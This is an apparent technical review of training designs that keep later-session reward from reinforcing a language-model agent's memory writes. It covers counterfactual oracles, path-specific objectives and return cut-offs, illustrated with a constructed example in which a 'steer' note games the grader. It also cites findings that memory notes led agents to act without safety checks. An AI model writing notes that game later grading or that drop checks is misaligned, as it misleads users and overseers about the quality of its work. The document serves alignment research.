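# Training designs that stop later reward from reinforcing an AI system's memory writes

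## How later reward reaches a memory write

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task over many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, and each run starts with an empty context window (the text that the model can take in at once), so the model carries nothing over from one run to the next. Many developers therefore add an external memory, such as a text file, a database or a list of short entries, that persists between runs. A session is one run, from loading the memory to the last output. A memory write, or note, is text or data that the agent stores in one session and may read in a later one.

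Developers usually train an agent to write better notes with reinforcement learning, which makes a behaviour more likely when a high score follows it. A note is only shown to be useful once a later session has used it, so the obvious way to score the note is to use that session's score. But a later session can score well for bad reasons, and training on its score will favour any note that raises it, whether or not the developers intended this. Researchers have proposed several changes to training that would remove this incentive. Some score the later session with a memory that the agent did not choose, and some stop credit at the boundary between sessions. Others judge later sessions by the standards in force when the agent wrote the note, or have an overseer approve the note based on a forecast, before any outcome is known. It is difficult to remove the incentive and still teach the agent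 to write useful notes.

### Sessions and memory

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) compares an agent without memory to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who keeps old knowledge and skills but cannot learn anything new. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions but would never learn the job's common errors and odd cases. Herd's example of a useful memory is which folder a certain kind of report belongs in. The same store could also hold learned ways of hiding actions from supervisors, and Herd expects it to be difficult to prevent that kind of learning while keeping the useful kind. In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory. About a year later, in *Memory-R2*, Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to insert, update and delete memory entries over conversations of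 up to 32 sessions.

An agent works through sessions numbered 1 to T. In session t, it loads the memory M(t), works on its task, writes the note W(t) and earns the reward R(t). The system then builds the next memory, M(t+1), from M(t) and W(t). If the agent writes nothing, W(t) is an empty note.

Published systems work in much the same way. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent reads from its memory bank, acts, and appends an entry to form the next bank. In the system of Yan and colleagues, a fixed rule takes the old bank, a newly extracted fact and the chosen operation, and returns the new bank. They write that memory "turns the agent's past actions into part of its future environment". A memory's influence can also last beyond one session. In *MemQ* (2026), memories that the agent retrieves for one task help it build the memories it uses in later tasks, so a note can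 still affect those tasks after the agent has deleted it.

### Reward, return and the policy gradient

A reward is a number that a grader (a person, a program or another model) gives to what the agent did. The return of an action is the sum of the rewards that training credits to that action. The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability, in each situation, to every action the agent could take.

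Policy-gradient methods, the family that developers mostly use to train language models by reinforcement, adjust the policy directly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the family to a product of two quantities. One is the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that the action becomes more likely. The other is a number for how good the outcome was. If the number is positive, the update makes the action more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. For a note, the update is:

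Δθ ∝ [R(t) + R(t+1) + … + R(T)] · ∇θ log πθ(W(t) | M(t), x(t))

Here θ is the model's parameters, and πθ(W(t) | M(t), x(t)) is the probability that the model writes W(t) after loading M(t) and seeing x(t), everything else in the session. The gradient term, ∇θ log πθ, is the direction to change θ to make W(t) more likely. The term in brackets is the return. Training averages these updates over many sampled runs.

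The bracket starts at R(t) because an action cannot change rewards that came before it. Textbooks often state this as common sense; *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (Siboni, 2026) gives the algebra. A reward at step t depends only on what happened up to step t, so when one differentiates the sum of rewards term by term, the gradient term for an action multiplies only rewards from the same step or later. One can also start with the full sum and show that earlier rewards cancel. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, so a reward that was already fixed when the agent chose pushes those probabilities up and down by amounts that average to zero.

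So W(t) gets credit for R(t+1) and every later reward. This follows from summing rewards across sessions, without a separate rule that rewards notes for their consequences. A developer who sums rewards this way to make an agent better at long projects therefore also assigns its notes credit for later rewards. The same result shows that if the agent writes its note after finishing the current session's work, the score for that work is already fixed and provides no information about which note to write. Apart from any penalty for writing the note, only later rewards provide that information.

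The developer chooses where the sum ends, sometimes without noticing. *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the term "incentivized episode" for the span of time over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise. This span depends on which consequences affect the gradients, regardless of what the developer counts as one episode. If the update for W(t) contains R(t+1), the incentivized episode covers at least two sessions, even if the developer thinks of each session as a separate episode.

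Developers can also discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward one session ahead counts γ times its value and a reward two sessions ahead counts γ² times. Lambert notes that training on human feedback usually sets γ to 1, which means no discounting. That convention comes from training on single responses, where it is harmless for present purposes. Over a chain of sessions, it gives a reward thirty sessions away the same weight as one in the next session.

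### Affecting a later session and being rewarded for it

Memory exists so that notes can affect later sessions, but whether training rewards a note for that effect depends on the objective the developer picked. An agent's notes could change later sessions a great deal without getting any credit for the change in training.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, make the same separation for a system that selects social-media posts and earns reward for clicks. The system has an incentive to change its users' opinions because the posts influence those opinions, which in turn influence the clicks. They argue that little can be done about the posts' influence on people, but that a designer can change the objective, for instance by rewarding the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions would predict. The designer of a recommender would be happy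 if posts had no effect on opinions, whereas the designer of an agent's memory wants its notes to have large effects.

### Control incentives

An agent has a control incentive over a variable if changing that variable is a way to raise the objective it trains on. The standard tool for finding such incentives is the causal influence diagram. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) introduces it as a graph with three kinds of node: squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it optimises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first can influence the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides.

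Carey and colleagues prove that, in a diagram with one decision, a control incentive over a variable X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward. For a note, that path is the memory path, which runs from W(t) to M(t+1), then to what the agent does in session t+1, and then to R(t+1). If R(t+1) is part of the return for W(t), the diagram permits a control incentive over the memory.

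Under the formal definition behind the test, an agent has a control incentive over a variable X if, for every optimal policy, changing only X to the value it would have had under some other decision would change the expected return. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, restate this as an "instrumental control incentive" and point out that side effects do not count. If a variable cannot affect the reward, the agent has no incentive over it, even if an optimal agent always changes it in the same way. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, warn that in practice an agent without the incentive may still affect the variable systematically while pursuing something else.

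The theorem covers a single decision, but a chain of sessions contains many. The usual solution is to fix a policy for the later decisions and treat them as part of the environment. For memory, this means assuming how later sessions will read and use their notes, then asking which note is best under that assumption.

An arrow in a diagram means only that one thing can depend on another. Everitt and colleagues therefore hold, in the reward-tampering paper, that a diagram can prove that an instrumental goal is absent but never that one is present. A diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is, as the *Agent Incentives* paper acknowledges. Carey and colleagues caution that cutting the path through one variable achieves little if another variable can stand in for it. For example, an agent that cannot gain from writing to its memory file might get the same benefit by leaving a comment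 in the user's code, if the next session will read the code.

The reward-tampering paper shows that if every path from a variable to the reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative about something else. The memory path often has this form, since a stored note does nothing until a later session acts on it. This offers limited reassurance, because the note can be informative about the grader. A note that records which kinds of work the grader scores too generously will raise later reward for that reason. The result also assumes that later decisions are optimal, and a language model may just follow the note's instructions even when that isn't optimal.

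An incentive also does not guarantee that a trained model will act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) defines an incentive by whether a behaviour can increase the learner's performance, and calls the incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if it were absent. If the training objective lets later reward reach memory writes, that is therefore a reason to expect bad notes, but experiments are needed to show whether they appear. If training does instil the habit of writing them, the habit should persist after training. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, observe that an agent with frozen parameters gets no reward in deployment but still acts as if it were optimising its earlier reward.

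### A constructed example with three notes

The following example is constructed. Its numbers come from no experiment, and their only job is to make the designs comparable.

An agent does one task per session for the same user, and an automatic grader scores each task. At the end of a session, the agent can leave one of three notes. "Blank" is an empty note. "Fact" records something true and useful about the project, such as which settings the user's software needs. "Steer" leads the next session to do an easier task than the one the user set, and the grader scores the result too highly.

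| | Blank | Fact | Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured reward of the next session | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| True value of the next session | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Overseer's forecast of the note's usefulness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Cost of writing the note | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Score under ordinary training | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.89 |

The measured reward is what the grader reports, and the true value is what the work is worth to the user. The two agree for "blank" and "fact" and differ by 0.7 for "steer". An overseer reads the note when the agent writes it and forecasts how much good it will do, with an empty note as zero. This overseer is decent but imperfect. The forecast for "fact" is a little below the real gain of 0.3, and the forecast for "steer" is slightly positive even though that note leaves the user worse off than no note at all.

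Ordinary training adds the next session's measured reward and the penalty for writing. The score for the current session's work doesn't affect the choice, because it is the same whichever note follows. The totals are 0.40, 0.69 and 0.89, so training selects "steer", which has 0.2 more measured reward than "fact" but 0.5 less true value. "Steer" is a small example of a multi-step reward hack, an undesired strategy in which an early step earns its reward only through a later one.

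Longer horizons widen the gap. If a note stayed in memory for ten sessions and had the same effect in each, "fact" would score 6.99 and "steer" 8.99.

The agent can end up here without a plan. Suppose it starts by writing each note a third of the time, so the average score is 0.66. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable preference per note, each update depends on how far a note's score is above or below the average. "Steer" scores 0.23 above it, "fact" 0.03 above and "blank" 0.26 below, so the first updates make both "steer" and "fact" more common. As the agent writes "steer" more often, the average rises past 0.69, the score for "fact", and from then on training lowers the preference for "fact". A developer who looked only at the early part of the run would see useful notes becoming more common.

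The result also depends on how often the agent writes each note at the start. Suppose instead that it writes "blank" half the time, "steer" once in a thousand sessions, and "fact" otherwise. The first expected update to the preference for "fact" is then about 210 times as large as the one for "steer", because the policy gradient weights each note by how often the agent tries it. A short training run could therefore end with an agent that mostly writes facts, even though the incentive towards "steer" remains and could take effect with more training or a lucky sample. This makes a brief experiment in which "steer" stays rare weak evidence that a design has removed the incentive.

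The control incentive can also be calculated here. Suppose the agent writes "steer", at its usual cost, but the next session runs with the memory that "blank" would have left. The score falls from 0.89 to 0.39, so the agent has a control incentive over the memory. Without "steer" on the list, "fact" becomes the best note, and the same substitution lowers its score from 0.69 to 0.39. This is also a control incentive, but a desirable one. The diagram is the same in both cases because both notes earn their reward along the same path, so blocking one incentive in the diagram would also block the other.

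### Two tests for a design

One test of any design that claims to fix this is whether later reward still reaches the note. Checking this requires tracing every route from W(t) to the quantity that training maximises, through the stored memory or anything that could stand in for it. The test concerns only the training objective, so a design can pass without limiting how much notes change later sessions.

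Some part of the training signal has to score "fact" above "blank" by more than the 0.01 penalty for writing, or the agent will learn to leave its memory empty. If later reward doesn't provide that signal, another source must, such as an overseer's judgement or a separate measure of usefulness, and the quality of the notes then depends on the quality of that source.

Ordinary training teaches the system to record the fact, since "fact" scores 0.29 higher than "blank", but it also leaves the incentive to steer. Discounting later reward does not fix this. With a discount factor γ on the next session, "blank" scores 0.4γ, "fact" scores 0.7γ − 0.01 and "steer" scores 0.9γ − 0.01. "Steer" wins when γ is above 0.02, and "blank" wins when it is below. No value of γ puts "fact" first, because discounting weakens the incentive to record the fact and the incentive to steer by the same factor.

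## Theory: scoring later sessions with a memory the agent did not choose

Instead of discounting later reward, a developer can let the note affect the next session as usual but take the training reward from a separate run of that session in which the note has no effect. Researchers first developed this idea for question-answering systems.

### The counterfactual oracle

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can act only by answering questions, but its answers can still change the world. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 comparison of safety frameworks gives the example of a system that predicts a company's stock will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company may go bankrupt, and the system then earns full reward for an accurate answer. Training an oracle on accuracy alone therefore gives it an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

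Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove this incentive with a random event E, which they call an erasure. E happens with a small probability, and when it does, nobody ever reads the answer. Instead, an automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle a reward R. If E does not happen, the oracle gets zero reward and its episode ends before anyone reads the answer. The reward is therefore I(E) · R, where I(E) is 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not.

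Suppose the question asks for a number F, such as a company's profit. For R, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule, which is a score whose expected value is highest when the answer o equals the expected value of F. One example is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². Since the factor I(E) sets the reward to zero in every other case, the best answer is 𝔼[F | E], the expected value of F given an erasure. After an erasure nobody has read o, so o cannot influence F:

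𝔼[F | E, o] = 𝔼[F | E]

The oracle gains nothing by changing the world, but a correct answer still earns more than a wrong one.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction was erased before anyone saw it, company number i earned 26 − i. If the prediction was public, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a public prediction earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero when the predictions were erased, but not when they were public.

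They add two warnings that also matter for memory. First, the answers people read are only as good as the automatic check on the answers they don't read. For example, a question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Second, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle's best answer could then assume that people will read the second one's.

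Everitt and colleagues draw the design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they do not. The reward comes only from the second. They expected this construction to help with incentive problems in many other settings. For memory, the two copies would be two runs of the next session. One loads the note and serves the user, and the other runs without the note and supplies the reward.

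### Ignoring the effect through one channel

Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, had already written down a more general objective, based on an idea from Chris Olah. Let A be the agent's action, B something the action may affect, and C an outcome that depends on both. The goal is to choose A so as to maximise a utility U(C) while ignoring whatever A does to B. In Taylor's first example, C is the agent's reward and B is the source code of the program that computes it. The objective is:

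v_d(d′) = 𝔼[U(C)], where A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))

Here d is the agent's usual distribution over actions, d′ is a candidate replacement, and do(A) means setting A from outside. The formula draws one action from d, which determines B, and another from d′, which determines everything else. A distribution d is optimal if no candidate scores higher than d itself while B comes from d. If B were a memory, the next session would load a note that the same agent wrote in a separate attempt at the current session.

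Taylor tests this on a game with a shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, utility is the number of paperclips the agent makes. If someone presses it, utility is 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button and then shutting down, and 0 for making paperclips. Making ten paperclips causes a human to press the button, and the agent can also destroy the button and make nine. The only optimal behaviour is to mix shutting down at once with making ten paperclips. At even odds, each scores 5 if the button's state is drawn independently. But in the real game both earn 0, because each leads to the button state in which it scores nothing. An agent that ignores a channel can therefore do badly in ways it could have foreseen.

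A commenter on Taylor's post found a related fault. Suppose a coin flip decides whether someone will press the button, and the agent sees the coin before it acts. Taylor's objective draws the button independently of the coin, so the agent ignores the coin. The same fault would arise with memory if an agent could tell that the next session will load a faulty memory, and could prepare for it, but its training reward came from a run with a sound one.

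*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor, directly makes B independent of the action. This requires someone to choose a probability distribution over B that does not depend on the action.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues extend the idea to many steps and have the designer choose the substitute. They split the environment's state into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. They call state delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberately acting on it can easily do harm. Their main example is a user's preferences. An agent's memory fits the definition fairly well, because developers struggle to write down what a good memory contains, and a few words in it can redirect a later session.

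Even if the reward function leaves out Z, an agent can still increase its reward by changing Z, because Z affects S at the next step and S affects the reward. A grader that never opens the memory file will still score the agent too highly on the easier task that "steer" produces.

The solution uses a path-specific effect, a concept from Judea Pearl's work on causality. To measure the effect of an action a, one compares it with a default action ā but lets the difference travel only along chosen arrows of the causal diagram. Everything that the other arrows carry stays as it would have been under ā. For delicate state, Farquhar and colleagues show that the resulting objective equals, apart from a constant,

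U(π, a, Z_ā)

This is the return when the agent takes action a and then follows policy π, while at every later step the delicate state Z has the value it would have had under the default action ā. Statisticians call this a nested counterfactual. An imagined run with the default action gives the values of Z, which are then used in a second run with the real action to get the return.

An agent trained on this objective has no control incentive over Z (their Proposition 1). The proof takes the diagram of the environment and, from the current step on, deletes every arrow that leads from an action or robust state into delicate state. No directed path then runs from the action to Z, so the path criterion from the *Agent Incentives* paper rules out a control incentive. Variables that depended on Z now depend on Z_ā, so the ordinary return in the cut diagram equals the objective above. An agent that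 maximises the path-specific objective in the real environment therefore has the same behaviour and incentives as one that maximises ordinary return in the cut environment.

Deleting the arrows from S to Z matters because an agent can affect memory indirectly. It could leave a comment in the user's code during session t, and session t+1 could copy the comment into its own notes. Under the path-specific objective, the agent gets no reward for the resulting memory, because scoring uses the memories from the default run.

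### Rerunning a session with substituted memory

Farquhar and colleagues did not apply their objective to the notes of language-model agents. For a single later session, it would apply as follows.

1. The agent finishes session t and writes W(t), and the system builds the real memory M(t+1) as usual.
2. A default policy supplies another note for the same session, and the system uses it to build a substituted memory.
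3. Before session t+1 starts, the developer copies everything else it will depend on, such as the user's files and the task.
4. The real session loads M(t+1) and does the user's work. Its reward gives W(t) no credit.
5. The agent runs the session again from the copy, this time with the substituted memory, and the grader scores this rerun.
6. The update for W(t) uses the rerun's reward in place of R(t+1).

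*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a similar separation for agents that plan with a model of the world. The agent finds the best action in a deliberately altered model and then performs that action in the real world.

Nothing in the rerun depends on the stored text of W(t), so later reward can no longer reinforce the note through memory. It can still reinforce a comment in the user's code, because the rerun starts from the copied files. The developer could also declare the files delicate and substitute them, but then the agent would get no credit for good work that later sessions build on.

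The design fails the second test, which is that training should still teach the agent to write useful notes. With a blank memory as the substitute, "fact" and "steer" both fall to 0.39 while "blank" stays at 0.40, so the agent stops writing. It also stops with a better substitute, from a default policy that always records the useful fact. The agent then earns 0.70 in the rerun, so "blank" scores 0.70 and "fact" and "steer" each score 0.69. A note can help only through memory, so an objective that excludes the memory path counts only the penalty for writing.

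The rerun can still teach the agent how to work with a memory. In *CoReMem*, Li, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent on successive tasks in the same repository, using memories written by a frozen copy of the base model. Each training group mixed sessions with such a memory, sessions with no memory, and one session with a memory from a different repository. The agent therefore does worse if it blindly follows the memory from the wrong repository or ignores one from the right repository. Every session in a group started from a copy of the repository as the previous task had left it, as step 3 requires. After this training, a 27-billion-parameter model with memory solved 25.7% of test tasks, compared with 21.0% for the untrained model without memory.

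That comparison does not separate the effect of training from the effect of having a memory. The setup also wasn't meant to remove an incentive. Later results did shape the notes, because Li and colleagues chose the memory format by measuring which parts of a past session saved steps in the next one. But they settled the format before training the agent, and the agent's updates did not train it to write notes.

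### Choosing the substitute

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to set the delicate state n steps ahead, given the robust state s_t and delicate state z_t at the time of the decision. The last column gives the equivalent of each for agent memory.

| Substitute | Value of Z at step t+n | Counterpart for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | A sample from what a trusted policy would lead to, given s_t and z_t | A frozen model writes the notes |
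| State baseline | A sample from a rule for how Z tends to change, given s_t and z_t | A script records the files changed and the commands run |
| Fixed state | z_t, unchanged | The memory from before the note, M(t) |

They regard the policy baseline as the most principled if the designer can simulate the whole system well enough. The other two are rougher. A state baseline requires knowing how the delicate state normally develops, and a fixed state works if the delicate state would have changed little anyway. That assumption is weak for a memory over a long project, because the old snapshot soon describes files and plans that no longer exist.

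Conditioning on the present state partly fixes the problem with the coin. If the coin has already landed, its result is part of the state the default run starts from, so the substitute memory can reflect it.

With any method, the substitute memory must not depend on the action under evaluation, even indirectly. A developer can easily break this rule by accident, for example by saving a snapshot of the agent's memory every ten sessions and using the latest one in all reruns. The snapshot from session 10 contains the note from session 3. If the return for that note includes the rerun of session 11, the agent can be rewarded for the note's effect on that session. Farquhar and colleagues find the same problem in an earlier method that moves learners between environments but reuses each environment after a fixed number of steps, which reduces the control incentive without removing it. The developer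 can avoid the problem by scoring each note only with memories from before it, or by ending its return when the snapshot changes.

### Subtracting a baseline leaves the path open

A developer who has run the next session with and without the note might subtract one score from the other. This does not remove the incentive, although it resembles substitution and needs the same two runs.

Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, use subtraction to train a model that rewrites a short memory after each chunk of a long document. A frozen reader, an untrained model that uses the memory, then extracts information from the chunks. Let F(t, j) be the reader's score on chunk j with the memory as it stands after rewrite t. The gain from rewrite t on that chunk is F(t, j) − F(t−1, j), and its Memory Gain is the sum of these differences over the current chunk and all later ones. The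 return G(t) adds up the Memory Gains of rewrite t and every rewrite after it. For each chunk, the intermediate memories cancel, which leaves

G(t) = [F(t, t) + F(t+1, t+1) + … + F(N, N)] − Φ(t)

with Φ(t) = F(t−1, t) + F(t−1, t+1) + … + F(t−1, N)

The bracketed term is the ordinary return. Φ(t) is the reward the agent would have received on the remaining chunks if the old memory had not changed.

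The old memory and the remaining chunks determine Φ(t) before the model samples its rewrite w. Like a reward from an earlier session, it therefore adds nothing to the policy gradient on average:

Φ(t) · Σ_w πθ(w) ∇θ log πθ(w) = Φ(t) · Σ_w ∇θ πθ(w) = Φ(t) · ∇θ 1 = 0

Subtracting the baseline does not change the expected update, so it preserves every incentive in the original objective. This suits Tang and colleagues, who want to keep the objective and reduce the noise in its estimate. In one test with an untrained writer, they reduced that noise by about a quarter. They note that the equivalence holds for the underlying objective but not for each finite-sample update of their training algorithm.

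In the three-note example, subtracting the score of a blank memory changes the scores from 0.40, 0.69 and 0.89 to 0, 0.29 and 0.49. "Steer" still scores 0.20 higher than "fact". The average also falls by 0.40, so each note's distance from the average stays the same, and so does the first expected update.

Relative to "blank", "steer" raises the score by 0.49, which combines 0.50 through the memory and −0.01 from the penalty for writing. The path-specific objective keeps only the −0.01, while subtraction keeps both parts and removes only the 0.40 that the agent would have earned anyway.

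Li and colleagues also measure the value of a memory as the difference between sessions with and without it. They credit that value to the steps of the later session that use the memory, and a frozen model writes the notes. If a developer instead credited the same difference to a trainable model that wrote the notes, "steer" would again earn more than "fact".

### Substituting only the delicate part of a memory

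Farquhar and colleagues substitute only the delicate state and still reward the agent's effects on robust state as usual. This suggests dividing the memory into two fields, one for checkable information about the project, such as settings and file locations, and one for advice on how to approach later tasks. The rerun would load the real project field and a default version of the advice field. This design is an inference from their theory, which they did not propose for agent memory.

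If the memory divides cleanly into project and advice fields, the design passes both tests. "Fact" goes into the project field and keeps its score of 0.69. "Steer" goes into the advice field, which the rerun replaces, so it scores 0.39, just under the 0.40 for "blank". The agent therefore learns to record the fact.

However, the agent could word the steer as a fact and put it in the project field. It might write that the full test suite does not run on this machine and that earlier sessions used the short one. The next session would do the easier version of the task, and the note would score 0.89 again. The objective removes the incentive to influence the advice field but leaves a strong incentive to influence the project field. Training would favour any wording that gets a steer into the project field, whatever rule is used to sort entries.

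Narrower fields leave less room for this. Li and colleagues restricted their notes mostly to "anchors", their term for references to places in the repository and commands that run or test the code. At the median, these notes saved the next session as many steps as loading the whole record of the previous session, with 6% of the text. A narrow format can therefore keep much of a note's usefulness, at least in coding. It would not prevent all steering, since a note could still include a test command that skips the hard cases.

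Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a second kind of oracle, which relies on the same sort of restriction and may only choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. They warn that two answers can be safe separately but dangerous together, and that the system must settle the reward for each answer before it gives the next. A memory that collects entries over many sessions breaks that condition when training assigns credit across all those sessions.

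### Checking accuracy when nobody loads the note

A design based on the counterfactual oracle could also keep notes useful. Most of the time, the system stores the note for later sessions and gives it no reward. Occasionally, at random, it withholds the note from every later session, and a checker rewards the accuracy of the note's claims. Because no later session reads a rewarded note, a note can't earn reward by influencing one. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed this kind of erasure for oracles, and applying it to memory is again an inference.

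If erasures happen one time in ten and the 0.01 writing penalty applies every time the agent writes, the reward for an accurate note that the checker sees must be more than 0.10, or the agent will prefer to write nothing. If erasures happen one time in a hundred, the reward must be more than 1. Applying the penalty only after an erasure removes this problem. Erasures also make sessions worse for the user. At one in ten, they lower the average true value of a session that should have had "fact" from 0.70 to 0.67.

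A bigger difficulty is that an agent rewarded for accuracy could fill its memory with true statements that are easy to check but useless, such as folder names. The developer can counter this by choosing the questions, such as which settings the user's software needs. The agent then learns to answer those questions well, but not which questions are worth asking, which is much of the skill of taking notes.

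The problem from the experiment with the 26 companies also applies here. A note that forecasts how long a migration will take is rewarded when the next session has not read the forecast, so it may be wrong for sessions that have. Statements about things a reader will not change, such as the library version a project requires, avoid this problem. The rule against asking again also applies. If the system deletes a note and then has the agent write a replacement for the next session, the note under evaluation describes a world in which somebody reads the replacement.

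*TRUSTMEM* (2026) comes close to part of this design. Its training includes a verifier that scores each memory update separately from any later use of the memory. But the training also rewards the usefulness of the final memory, so later reward can still reinforce the agent's memory writes.

### What experiments cannot measure

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone cannot identify path-specific effects beyond a single step. This is because the robust state has two roles, which require different versions of the user's files, and no single run contains both. After session t, the scored run must use the files as the agent left them, but the substituted memory for session t+2 has to come from a run in which the files are as the default policy would have left them.

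A simulator can produce both by starting two runs from the same point and giving them the same chance events. A developer can do roughly this for an agent that works on copied files with fixed random seeds, but cannot copy a real person, and a user's next request may depend on what the last session did. Farquhar and colleagues accept approximations. A poor estimate of the substitute makes the score less accurate, but there is still no control incentive as long as the estimate does not depend on the action.

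The method also takes a lot of compute over long horizons. For a chain of ten sessions, scoring every note on all later sessions with a fixed memory takes 45 reruns. A policy baseline needs another 36 sessions to produce the substitutes.

### Notes that do harm without an incentive

Removing an agent's incentive to influence a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as being unlikely to be harmed by actions not aimed at it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut when handled at random. They consider stability hard to prove and a matter of degree. Users' preferences were not stable in their recommender simulation and drifted even without the incentive.

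This design's effect depends heavily on whether memory is stable. If writing does not lower the reward and the rerun replaces the whole memory, all three notes score 0.40. Training then has no direct effect on what the agent writes, and the notes reflect whatever habits the model already had.

Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such habits in *The Memory Trap*. In one experiment, users told agents during minor coding chores that they didn't need to keep asking for confirmation, and the agents wrote notes about it. In later sessions, agents were given these notes and simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing a payment, in which a check would have revealed a problem. Without memory, the two main models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, acted without checking in under 1% of runs. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the set of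 tasks, and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. The experiment did not reward the agents for later unsafe actions.

A model that rated 599 of the notes judged 93% to be broader than what the user had said. But the ratings did not reliably predict which notes led to unsafe actions, so checking notes for overbroad wording would miss some harmful ones. Notes also affected later judgments. With notes written after users had complained about feedback that let errors through, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

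These rates show that an agent's memory can be unstable in the sense that Farquhar and colleagues warn about. They do not measure how often ordinary use goes wrong, because Liang and colleagues chose later tasks where the notes should not have applied.

The same results complicate the choice of a default policy. The notes in this experiment came from frontier models, so a frozen frontier model, which seems a natural choice to write the substituted notes, might write harmful ones too. A simple script could instead store raw transcripts of the earlier sessions. On tasks with a single decision, the two main models' own notes led to unsafe actions 4 to 20 times as often as transcripts did. But on tasks where the agent worked through a batch of reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, transcripts were about as bad as notes for Sonnet 4.6 and slightly worse for Opus 4.7.

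## Theory: stopping credit at the memory boundary

A developer needs neither a substitute memory nor reruns if training never passes a later session's reward back to the note. The next session loads the real note, does the user's work and earns its reward as usual. That reward trains what the agent did in that session, but not how an earlier session wrote the note.

### Where to make the cut

Some models store their memory as an array of numbers that the network computes. Let θ be the model's parameters, m(θ) the memory they produce in one session, and r(θ, m) the reward of a later session that loads it. By the chain rule, the full gradient has two terms:

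dr/dθ = ∂r/∂θ + (∂r/∂m) · (dm/dθ)

The first term comes from how the later session uses its memory, and the second from how the earlier session wrote it. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when computing how to change the model. Applying one to m deletes the second term and leaves ∂r/∂θ. It doesn't change the stored numbers, so the later session reads the same memory with or without it.

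A text note has no such derivative, because the model samples words one at a time. It would be easy to conclude that text notes are already cut off from later reward, but the policy gradient does not need a derivative through the text. It multiplies the gradient term for the note by whatever return the developer assigns, so the cut has to be in the return. Ordinary training sums every reward from R(t) to R(T). With the cut, only R(t) remains, and the update for a note is

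R(t) · ∇θ log πθ(W(t) | M(t), x(t))

A developer can stop later rewards from reinforcing a memory note by ending every action's return at the session boundary, or by excluding only the note's tokens (words and word fragments) from updates that use those rewards.

| | Return for the note | Return for other work in session t |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | R(t) + … + R(T) | R(t) + … + R(T) |
| Note's tokens left out of later updates | R(t) | R(t) + … + R(T) |
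| Return ends at the session boundary | R(t) | R(t) |

If training withholds later reward only from the note's tokens, the agent can still earn that reward through a comment in the user's code. Ending every return at the memory boundary prevents this, whereas a rerun that substitutes only the memory does not. However, the agent then gets no credit for groundwork, such as tidy code that makes the next session easier. Both versions also require a separate score for each session, because a single score for a whole chain of sessions provides no R(t) at which to end the return.

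Some methods for language agents deliberately extend the return across sessions. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) adds the returns of later episodes to an action's return within its own episode, weighting each later return by a power of a discount factor, γ_traj. This is meant to make the agent explore in early episodes and use what it finds in later ones. Setting γ_traj to 0 gives the session-bounded return and removes that reason to explore. *MAGE* (2026) scores each episode by its improvement on the one before and also credits earlier actions with later returns. With two episodes and no discounting, the first episode's result cancels out, so its actions get credit only for the result of the second.

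### What the agent learns about writing

In the three-note example, the cut leaves only the penalty for writing, so the returns are 0 for "blank" and −0.01 each for "fact" and "steer". The differences between these returns are the same as in a rerun with a substituted memory. Later reward no longer favours "steer", but nothing favours "fact" either, unless the session's own reward includes a score for the note's quality, such as an overseer's approval.

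With the cut, training pushes the agent only weakly towards "blank". If the agent starts by writing each note a third of the time, "blank" scores about 0.007 above the average. Under ordinary training, "steer" scored 0.23 above the average, so the first update towards "steer" was about 35 times as large. In a short run with the cut, the agent would therefore keep writing much as it did before, and a developer could mistake its old habits for a result of training.

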